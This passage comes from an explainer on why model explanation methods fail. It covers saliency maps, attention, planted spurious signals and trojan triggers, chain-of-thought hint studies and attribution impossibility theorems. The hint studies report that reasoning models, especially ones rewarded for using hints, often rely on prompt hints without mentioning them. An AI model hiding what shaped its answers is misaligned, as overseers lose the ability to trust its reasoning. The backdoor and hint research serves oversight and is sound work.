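Here $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. They expected a value close to 1, but none of the five methods they tested in 2021 (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) reached this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture. Random scores would average 40%.

However, the measure penalizes noisy maps heavily. Suppose the watermark covers 5% of the pixels and each of them scores 10, while every other pixel scores 0.5. The watermark would be obvious in the heatmap, but its share of the attribution is only $50 / (50 + 47.5)$, or 51%.

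For some of the planted features, the right value isn't close to 1. Suppose a scene has brightness $b$ and the edit lowers the centre to $b - 0.2$ in positive pictures. A dark centre doesn't settle the label, because the whole scene may be dark. A network that subtracts the brightness of the centre from that of the surroundings gets 0.2 for positive pictures and 0 for negative ones, so it is always right. The surroundings alone carry no information about the label, but the network has to compare the centre with them, so a faithful explanation should give them credit. This problem hardly applies to the watermark, which a network can recognise from its own pixels.

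A network can also rely on the absence of a watermark, so Zhou and colleagues counted the place where it would have been as part of the planted region. In their 2021 tests, the methods often detected a watermark that was present better than one that was missing. The researchers suggested that the network responds to a watermark if there is one and otherwise defaults to "negative". LIME also has trouble with missing watermarks because its changes to a picture can easily hide a watermark but are unlikely to create one. Explanations of negative labels are therefore more likely to mislead people than explanations of positive ones.

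SHAP's results for watermarks were the most encouraging. The share of SHAP's attribution that fell on the watermark rose as the network became more accurate during training. For other methods and features in the 2021 tests, the trend was weak or noisy. SHAP also did better when the watermark was larger, which is unfortunate because people mainly need help with features they would overlook.

In another 2021 experiment, Zhou and colleagues varied $r$ between 0.5 and 1, which made the birds useful again. For a perfect network, they used the Shapley value to divide the gain in accuracy between the planted feature and the rest of the picture. The planted feature's share was at least $1.5 - r$. If $r = 0.7$, the birds alone allow at most 70% accuracy, and the planted feature should get at least 80% of the credit. SHAP's share for the watermark fell as $r$ rose, as it should, but its shares for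 the other features showed no such pattern. Zhou and colleagues found this concerning because SHAP approximates Shapley values. However, SHAP divides up a single output and their bound divides up accuracy over a whole dataset, so the two need not agree.

### The word "the" in beer reviews

Zhou and colleagues used the same design to test attention weights, which Jain and Wallace and then Wiegreffe and Pinter had argued about in 2019. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels. They then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, so that only the articles could predict the label.

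The recurrent network, closely modelled on Wiegreffe and Pinter's, exceeded 97% accuracy. In the 2021 test, articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Their average share of the attention over 11 training runs was 10.3%. Someone who took the most heavily weighted words as the reasons for the network's prediction would almost certainly have missed the articles.

In a sense, the weights describe the network's computation correctly. Each word's vector also contains information about its neighbours, so the network may attend to "beer" in "the beer" and get information about "the" from that word's vector. But a user sees only that "beer" has a large weight, and can't tell from this that the network is using "the".

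The most successful explanations in the study came from rationale models, which aren't post-hoc because the explanation is part of the model. One component selects a few words, and a second classifies the review from those words alone. In 2021 Zhou and colleagues trained two versions to keep between 7% and 15% of the words. Both selected the articles almost perfectly, except that one version mostly selected the first few words of each review when it kept the fewest words.

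They made the task harder by letting only the articles in one half of a review depend on the label. The articles in the other half were all "a" or all "the" at random. The rationale models still selected almost nothing but articles, but some of those articles came from the uninformative half. A reader would wrongly conclude that these words had affected the verdict.

### Birds against the sky and dogs among bamboo

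In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted several kinds of bug in image classifiers. For one bug, they pasted all the birds in a dataset onto sky backgrounds and all the dogs onto bamboo forest backgrounds. When shown the backgrounds without animals, the trained network labeled 97% of them as the animal they had been paired with.

In 2020, the researchers used the structural similarity index to compare the maps of 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that gives all the credit to the background. Integrated gradients scored 0.70, the gradient 0.62 and PatternAttribution 0.44, compared with practically zero for random noise. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the gradients and one that takes their variance, scored below 0.08.

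They also used a second ideal map, weighted by the method's own attribution for the empty background. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against it, and the variance version of SmoothGrad rose from 0.075 to 0.98. This comparison mostly measures whether adding an animal changes the map, so it can't show whether the map of the background was right.

Zhou and colleagues disputed even the first ideal map. In 2021 they trained a network on the same data and found that it could classify the pictures by the animal alone, by the background alone, or by both. High accuracy on empty backgrounds therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores the animals. A network could also detect a dog from the outline of the hole left in the background. These objections make the exact scores hard to interpret. But most of the methods assigned a lot of importance to the background, and a developer who saw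 those maps would have had good reason to investigate.

The methods did not help to detect wrong labels. In the 2020 test, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels and compared each mislabelled picture's map with the map from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. This may not be a flaw in the methods, because the network's accuracy on its training data was only 93.2%. It had probably not memorised all the wrong labels, and a map could reveal little about those it hadn't. The other two bugs were weights reset to random values and pictures from outside the training data. The results for the reset weights confirmed the earlier randomisation tests. In some settings, the maps for pictures from outside the training data looked like those from a network trained on the right kind of picture.

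Adebayo and colleagues (2020) then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a classifier of dog breeds. The testers saw pictures, predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. For a sound model, the median rating was 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For a model that relied on the background, the medians were 2, 2 and 3, in the same order. Most testers of this model said that the map hadn't highlighted what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Testers rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

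### Causes that nobody suspects

A tester who knows about the bamboo can look for it in the map. Developers usually don't know which spurious signal their model relies on, so Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied that case separately in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted three signals: a small hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. The tasks were to estimate a child's age from a hand X-ray, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays and to recognise dog breeds.

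To confirm that a network used a signal, they added the signal to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the pictures switched to the class with the planted signal, they counted the network as relying on it. They counted a network as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class. This check is more direct than testing empty backgrounds because it measures how the signal changes predictions on full pictures, but it doesn't show that the network uses only the signal.

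The table gives their 2022 results for the tag. Each number is the structural similarity between a method's map of a tagged picture and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A good method should score high for the network that relies on the tag and low for the one that ignores it.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
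|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For dogs, the normal network's gradient map was even closer to the ideal map than that of the network using the tag. Guided Backprop scored highest in every column, as expected, since it tends to redraw the picture, including the tag. In 2022, none of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

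If a developer doesn't suspect a tag and looks only at untagged pictures, no map can highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar the maps from a network with the planted signal were to those from a normal network on such pictures. In their 2022 test on hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for Guided Backprop and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods, a level of similarity they describe as weak. The planted signal had therefore changed those maps. But a developer with one network has no normal network to compare it with, and couldn't infer a hospital tag from a slightly different map of an untagged hand.

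They also tested two methods that don't produce saliency maps. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept for which the user supplies example pictures. In 2022 it detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised no false alarm for the normal network. It missed the blur even when they tested for it, and nothing in the scores for ordinary medical concepts indicated a problem. Influence functions picked up all three signals, in that more of the top-ranked training pictures contained the signal, but only when the user started from a test picture that also contained it.

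In a 2022 study with 200 participants, the researchers told one group about possible planted signals and told the other group nothing. Without any explanation, the median rating of the bad model was 4 out of 5. Among participants who had been told nothing, it was 3 with SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions, so the explanations made them somewhat more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, had TCAV and knew about the signals.

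### Recovering a planted trigger from synthetic images

Feature visualization and related tools have an advantage here because they don't need a picture that contains the cause. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could use such tools to discover "trojans", rules that make a network give a wrong answer whenever a trigger appears. For example, one network labelled pictures containing a fork as "cicada".

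They planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 by altering a small share of its training pictures. Four were patches, such as a smiley face pasted into 1 in 3,000 pictures. Four were styles, such as redrawing the whole picture in the texture of jaguar fur. The other four were natural objects, and for these they only relabeled pictures that already contained the object. The network's accuracy on normal pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points.

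Casper and colleagues (2023) first gave 16 saliency methods pictures with a patch in them and measured how well the methods' maps matched the patch's position. Most of the methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that 15 of the 16 did not consistently beat it.

They then used nine tools to make images that would push the network towards the wrong answer. For each trigger, 100 people saw ten images from one tool and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools. The best single tool adjusts a patch inside an image generator until the network gives the wrong answer for photographs with the patch pasted in. The averages below for each kind of trigger come from the 2023 results for individual triggers.

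| Trigger | How often it fooled the network | People who found it, best single tool | People who found it, all nine tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 92% to 98% | 51% | 58% |
| Styles | 82% to 100% | 12% | 8% |
| Natural objects | 31% to 43% | 80% | 81% |
| All 12 | | 47% | 49% |

The tools worked very well for some triggers. With the best tool, 98% of people found the fork and 99% found a sandwich. With one version of ordinary feature visualization, 97% found the smiley face but only 1% found a strawberry. For styles, people who saw all the images did worse than chance, so the images must have misled them.

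People found natural objects most easily, which is surprising because these triggers fooled the network least often. The questionnaire may partly explain this. For natural objects the options were words, such as "fork", whereas for patches and styles people had to match the synthetic images to reference pictures.

Casper and colleagues recommend combining tools, but in 2023 the gain over the best single tool was only 2 points and not statistically significant. Extra images can even make a trigger harder to identify. One tool's images led 69% of people to the strawberry, but only 35% found it when shown the images from all nine tools. In practice, people don't have eight options to choose from. Casper and colleagues also expect real faults to be harder to find, because planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the model's answer.

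### Hints in a language model's prompt

A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. People often read this text as an explanation of the answer, although, unlike a saliency map, it doesn't come from a separate computation on a finished model. Researchers can test the explanation by adding a known cause of the answer to the prompt.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. In one version, they showed the model a few solved multiple-choice questions in which the right option was always "A". If the model then chooses "A" for a new question that it would otherwise answer differently, the pattern must have influenced it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these experiments such cues systematically changed models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the models never mentioned the cues in their written reasoning.

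Researchers at Anthropic applied the test in 2025 to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They used six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. The researchers also trained models in settings where using a hint earned a higher reward. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

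Whether a model mentions a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young reports an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A wrong hint conflicts with the rest of the reasoning, which may be why the model mentions it.

### The 2026 replication

Young repeated the Anthropic test in 2026 on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, with 498 questions on school, university and professional subjects. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. He counted a hint as having influenced the model if its answer changed to the hinted option, which happened 10,276 times with the five hints that consisted of added text. (A sixth hint moved the hinted option to position A, but this changed only 186 answers.)

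A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. The overall acknowledgment rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models didn't do consistently better. Young also used a second procedure, which searched the reasoning for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

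| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

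The two procedures differ by more than 43 points for the professor's opinion, probably because they count different things. Suppose the model writes that a professor favours C and that it will work the problem out for itself, and then arrives at C. The word search counts this as an acknowledgment because the text mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor, and could reasonably conclude from the text that it did not. A user who reads the text would learn of the professor's opinion, but could easily believe that it had made no difference.

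Young found an acknowledgment rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the 39% from the Anthropic study. He attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. So none of these percentages is a fixed property of a model. The ranking of hints within one study is more informative, though it also depends on the judge.

The definition of influence also includes some coincidences. A model that changes its answer for another reason will sometimes pick the hinted option by chance, and then it has no influence to acknowledge. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so his data can't show how often this happened.

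Many users see only the final answer, not the reasoning. By a rough word search, the 12 models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young concludes that the models suppress the information. That seems too strong, since an answer to a multiple-choice question may be a single line that gives no reasons at all. Either way, a user who sees only that line doesn't learn about the hint.

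### What an unmentioned hint proves

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that these studies confuse an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A model's computation involves a vast number of operations, so no short text could list everything that affected the result. An explanation may therefore leave out the hint but still describe other parts of the reasoning accurately.

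They first repeated the usual test on three small language models, and at least 80% of the chains of thought failed. They then ran two other tests on the chains that failed. One replaces the reasoning with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. The other retrains the model to forget one step of the reasoning and checks whether the answer it gives without written reasoning changes. Depending on the model and the hint, up to 60% of the failed chains passed the three-dots test, and for some models more than half passed the retraining test.

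These results show that the reasoning often affects the answer, but it can do so without being accurate. Suppose a hint leads the model to write a bad argument for C, and that argument then leads it to choose C. Replacing the argument with dots may well change the answer, so the argument passes the test even though it misleads the reader about why the model argued for C.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question 128 times. They estimated the probability that at least one of $k$ chains of thought would mention the hint, counting only chains that led to the hinted answer. When the hint was a professor's opinion and $k = 16$, the probability was close to 0.9 for Google's gemma-3-4b but below 0.5 for the two Llama models. They take the increase with $k$ for this hint as a sign that the individual chains of thought were merely incomplete. For hints in the metadata or marked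 with black squares, increasing $k$ barely raised the probability.

This argument isn't convincing, because the probability rises with $k$ whenever the model mentions the hint at all. If it mentions the hint in 13% of its texts, the chance of at least one mention in 16 texts is $1 - 0.87^{16}$, or 89%. Someone who reads a single text still has an 87% chance of seeing no mention of it.

Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer, given the question $x$ and the reasoning $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the hint and the reasoning it produces. The direct and indirect effects are the averages over all questions of

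$$p(x_h, c) - p(x, c) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises the probability to 0.40, so the direct effect is 0.30. Leaving the hint out but inserting the reasoning produced with it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.35, so the indirect effect is 0.25.

When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three question sets, even when the reasoning didn't mention the professor. This rules out the view that the text only justifies an answer the model has already settled on. When the hint was the answer key in the metadata, the direct effect was generally larger, so more of the hint's influence bypassed the text.

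Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the language model used to detect mentions of the hint found only 31% of them, and that only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real. When they repeated the dots and forgetting tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words, their findings didn't change.

*Thought Branches* (2025) uses a related method to find where an unmentioned hint influences the model. The method restarts the model many times from different points in its reasoning and records the distribution of final answers. If the hinted answer becomes much more likely after one sentence, the hint probably had its effect there. A gradual rise suggests a slight bias in many sentences, each of which may look fine on its own.

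The disagreement is partly about what people want from the text. A developer may want to know whether the written steps contribute to the answer, and the indirect effect is good evidence that they do. An auditor may want to know whether a professor's opinion in the prompt changed the answer. A text that doesn't mention the opinion doesn't help with that, whether we call the text unfaithful or incomplete. The auditor could measure the two effects instead, but would first have to guess that the opinion was worth removing from the prompt.

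## Why so many explanations fail to pin down the model

A loan model may have thousands of parameters, but its explanation for one applicant is a list of perhaps ten numbers. To be readable, the list has to leave out almost everything about the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore treats an explanation as a compressed substitute for the model, built to answer a chosen set of questions. Because so much is left out, many different models have the same explanation, and a reader can't tell which one produced it.

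An attacker can also exploit it. Feature visualization shows only what activates a unit most strongly, so someone building a fooling circuit can choose how the unit responds to everything else. The edit to the logits exploits the opposite gap by changing something that affects the explanation but not the probabilities.

### What a unit's extremes reveal

Geirhos and colleagues worked out in 2024 how much feature visualization leaves undetermined. They assumed an ideal visualization that returns the inputs with the highest and lowest activation, and their activations. The user then tries to predict the activation $f(x)$ for another input $x$. Real visualizations provide less information, because the procedure can stop at a local optimum.

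Anyone can guess the midpoint between the two extremes, and this guess is never wrong by more than half the range:

$$\left| f(x) - \frac{f_{\max} + f_{\min}}{2} \right| \le \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

The 2024 theorem shows that no rule for reading the visualization can guarantee an error smaller than half the range. For any rule and any unit, there is another unit with the same visualization for which the rule is wrong by at least that much on some input.

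Two functions of a single number between 0 and 1 show why:

$$f(x) = x^{20}, \qquad g(x) = 1 - (1 - x)^{20}$$

Both functions have their minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, but at $x = 0.5$, $f$ is almost 0 and $g$ is almost 1. A guess of 0.5 for the value there is wrong by almost half the range for both functions, and any other guess is worse for one of them. The theorem concerns the error at the worst input, but in this example the average error is nearly as large. The curves are 0.90 apart on average, so any set of predictions has an average error of at least 0.45 for one of them.

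The result still holds if the user knows that the function is a neural network, that it consists of linear pieces, or that it never decreases, as in the example. It also holds for trained networks, but only in a weak sense, because Geirhos and colleagues count a network as trained if it would be the best fit for some dataset. This includes networks that nobody would get by training on photographs.

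Stronger assumptions help less than one might expect:

- **The function is convex**, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points. The error that the theorem guarantees drops from half the range to a quarter. For example, $x$ and $x^{20}$ are both convex and have the same extremes. At 0.5 they equal 0.5 and almost 0, so the best guess is wrong by about a quarter for both.
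- **The function has a known maximum slope.** If it rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1 and its slope can't exceed 1, it has to be a straight line. But if the slope can reach 2, the function may stay at 0 until halfway, or may already have reached 1 by then.
- **The function is linear.** This is enough if it has only one input. With two inputs, $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ both have their minimum at $(0, 0)$ and their maximum at $(1, 1)$, but at $(1, 0)$ they equal 0.9 and 0.1.

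The method is fully reliable under only two of the assumptions in the study, that the function is constant or that it is linear with one input. Any network worth visualizing is more complex than that. Looking at the photographs that activate a unit most has the same problem, because two simple functions can share their ten highest points and still differ close to them.

### Scores that fit opposite behaviour

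Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a comparable result for attributions. It has four premises:

1. The user wants to know how the output would change if one feature moved a little and the others stayed fixed. For example, a rejected applicant asks whether another year in the same job would help.
2. The user relies only on attributions from a method that is complete and linear. The scores of a complete method add up to the output's difference from the baseline average. Linearity means that if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both.
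3. The baseline includes values of the feature outside the range that the user is asking about. One training example with a different value is enough.
4. The model comes from a rich class, whose members can behave in any way near the applicant and still bend freely elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks qualify.

Suppose the applicant has been in the job for five years and the baseline is zero years. Model A gives a score of 0.3 at zero years and adds 0.04 for each year. Model B also starts at 0.3, rises to 0.7 over the first three years and then falls by 0.1 a year. Both give this applicant 0.5, so the attribution to time in the job is $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$ in both. But another year would raise the score in model A and lower it in model B. By linearity, the same can happen in a model with many features.

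The theorem covers every rule for turning the attribution into an answer. Let sensitivity be the probability that the rule detects a falling score, and specificity the probability that it correctly reports a rising one, each for the model on which the rule does worst. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin that comes up "falling" 30% of the time, regardless of the model, has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, so it already reaches this limit.

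A score of zero also can't be trusted to mean that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on survival. The theorem doesn't cover these rules, because it needs features with more than a few possible values and a rule is either applied or dropped. But the inference is still unsafe, because a rule's effects can cancel out. If a rule improves the result by 1 when a second rule is absent and worsens it by 1 when the second rule is present, the Shapley value averages the two effects to 0.

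The theorem doesn't apply to some other methods and questions. The gradient is 0.04 for model A and −0.1 for model B, so it gives the right answer for a small enough change. A user who knows the model is linear can work out the slope from the attribution. The user can also query the model directly. For example, if the output can't change faster than the feature, the 2022 formula gives five queries a 92% chance of detecting whether a 5% change in the feature moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and is roughly 20,000 for ten features.

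SHAP and integrated gradients meet both requirements in the theorem, but meeting them doesn't help with the user's question. People often overstate the theorem. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe it as a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the result is unsurprising because simple scores can't capture a highly non-linear model. But model B has only one bend, so the failure doesn't require a complicated model. *Sum-of-Parts* also reports its own impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

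Correlated features cause a different problem when people retrain a model. If income and monthly salary are almost duplicates, one training run may produce a model that relies on income, and another a model that relies on salary. A ranking that is faithful to each model then changes from run to run, so a stable ranking has to misdescribe one of the models or leave the two features tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a four-line proof, verified by a proof-checking program, that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete under such conditions. Here, "complete" means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, and has nothing to do with sums.

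### From the worst case to ordinary networks

These theorems prove that misleading cases exist, but not that they are common in practice. Model B misleads because someone chose where to put the bend. In experiments from 2021, people used visualizations to predict a unit's responses better than chance. That result is compatible with the theorem about visualizations, because the units in those experiments may not have been the worst possible ones.

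In 2022, Bilodeau and colleagues studied the average case using the models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a normal distribution. They asked whether the output rises or falls at $x = 1$. For a range of baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution was wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. For example, with $a = 1$, $n = 2$ and a baseline split equally between $-0.8$ and $0.8$, the output at 1 is 0 and the average output over the baseline is 0.64. The attribution is therefore $-0.64$, although the output is rising at $x = 1$.

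They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For each feature, they tested whether explanation methods could be used to predict if raising or lowering it would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to it at all. In these 2022 tests, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on images.

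These experiments are weaker evidence than they appear because Bilodeau and colleagues decided whether to raise a feature by checking whether its attribution exceeded a threshold. That test can fail even for a linear model. If $f(x) = \beta x$ and the baseline is the average, 0, the attribution is $\beta x$. When $\beta$ is positive, the output rises with $x$, but the attribution is negative whenever $x$ is below the average. Dividing the attribution by the difference between $x$ and the baseline would recover $\beta$ exactly.

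Integrated gradients generally did better in 2022 when the baseline was each feature's minimum. This explanation predicts that improvement, because nobody has a value below the minimum, but the results were still often close to chance. Each image test covered a single pixel, and few users would ask about pixels one at a time. The experiments are good evidence that a common way of reading SHAP scores fails on ordinary networks, but they don't show that the scores contain no information about those networks.

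### Four kinds of fragility

We can sort the failures of explanation methods by what goes wrong. An explanation may be insensitive to the model, sensitive to changes that don't matter, dependent on inputs unlike the data, or only one of many that fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons* instead sorts these failures by cause: estimation error, misspecification (no explanation of the permitted form fits the model well), non-identifiability, and a mismatch between what a method measures and what people claim. The table relates the two classifications.

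| Kind of fragility | Example | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|
| Insensitivity to the model | Guided Backprop gives two classes almost the same map | Mismatch with the claim |
| Sensitivity to irrelevant changes | Adding the same amount to every logit moves Grad-CAM's highlight | Mismatch, or estimation error if the change is due to chance |
| Off-data dependence | LIME describes the harmless rule that a lender wired in for artificial rows | Mismatch, sometimes with misspecification |
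| Non-identifiability | 85 circuits reproduce the XOR network's behaviour | Non-identifiability |

The remedy depends on why an explanation fails. LIME's scores vary between runs because it generates its artificial rows at random, and using more rows reduces this estimation error. If a lender's model switches between two rules, no single linear formula describes it well, so the user needs a more flexible kind of explanation. If a method measures the wrong thing, which is often why networks with random weights yield apparent findings, the user has to change either the method or the claim.

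More data of the same kind doesn't resolve non-identifiability. *The Dead Salmons* distinguishes two forms of it. In underspecification, which mainly affects attributions, probes and sparse autoencoders, many explanations fit the observations. Researchers can respond by restricting which explanations they allow. In overdetermination, which mainly affects causal methods, the network has several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. Suppose the output is the larger of two signals and both equal 1. Removing either signal leaves the output unchanged, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Removing both does change the output, so researchers need more varied interventions to deal with overdetermination.

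*The Dead Salmons* also treats manipulated saliency maps as a case of non-identifiability, because two very different maps accompany the same output. That doesn't necessarily follow when the attacker has changed the image, since the network's slope may really differ between the two inputs. The edit to the logits is a much clearer case of non-identifiability.

Non-identifiability also makes the analyst's choices matter more. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) builds on Méloux and colleagues' finding that a behaviour may not have a unique explanation. It varies seven defensible choices in circuit analysis, traces their effects through to a statement for a regulator, and concludes that the evidence doesn't hold up when those choices change.

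### The dispute over activation patching

Researchers disagree about how to classify one failure of activation patching, a causal method. Like the swaps in causal abstraction, activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with those from a run on another input. Researchers can also replace the activations along a single direction. They often find this direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains it to have the desired effect on the output.

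Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that such a patch can create a mechanism instead of finding one. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. The unit $h_2$ is connected but dormant, because it is 0 for every input. Only $h_3$ carries the signal from input to output. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, exactly what the model gives for an input of 5, even though the patch doesn't change $h_3$.

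They found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model that can work out who receives something. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then says John gave milk to someone, the model fills in "Mary". They looked for a direction that encodes which name comes first, and measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A 100% reduction means the average preference is gone. The places they examined included a layer that earlier work had found to play no significant part in the task. The table gives their 2023 results.

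| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found by DAS in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream (the running total that layers add to) | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found by DAS in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

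When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that can't influence the layer's output, most of the effect in the layer disappeared. In the residual stream most of it remained, and they present this as a success for the method. They expect the illusion in any such layer that lies between two parts of a network when information passes between those parts without going through the layer.

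Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test also rejects the direction that carries the signal in the copying network. They split $(0, 0, 1)$ into a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a connected part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with only the connected part gave 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect.

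That calculation uses the connected part at its reduced length of about 0.45, whereas the patch that Makelov and colleagues define uses directions of length 1. Rescaled, the direction is $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$. The difference between the two inputs' hidden values is $(4, 0, 4)$, so the output changes by

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{5}} \cdot \sqrt{5} = 4$$

and reaches 5. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it removes the loss entirely. Their broader objection survives, because the misleading direction passes the rescaled test as well. The network has only one output, so every direction that affects it has the same connected part, and the test can't separate good directions from bad ones. This problem is specific to the example, since the layer in GPT-2 has 768 outputs.

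They also object to the experiments, arguing that a patch that changes 4.2% of answers has failed to find anything. They point out that the preference measure can register a large effect even when the answer stays the same, such as when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure in 2023 by noting that several components often share a task, so three contributions of this size could change the answer together. That is a fair reason to count partial effects. The objection to the factual recall experiment is harder to answer, because each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts and may have learned only to produce one particular answer.

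Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion", because the patch reveals something true about the network's geometry. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) helps clarify this by proving that when a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the copying network the sum is exact. The directions $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ contribute 4 and −4, and $h_3$ contributes 4, for a total of 4.

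In a normal run, the first two contributions always cancel. Wu and colleagues are right that both exist, and Makelov and colleagues are right that a patch along one of them doesn't show how the network normally produces its output. In the terms of *The Dead Salmons*, the measure doesn't match the claim, because the patch measures what a direction could do if it changed alone, and researchers usually want to know what it does when everything changes together.

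The way researchers train the direction makes the problem worse. On a film-review task, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that a DAS direction in the last state before the output changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire input. The usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they changed only the objective, to match the effect of replacing the whole input, the direction's effect moved close to that target across 14 models. Even the successful direction in GPT-2's residual stream removed more of the preference than the whole stream did (140.7% against 123.6%), so part of its effect may also come from the training objective.

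## How to decide whether to rely on a method

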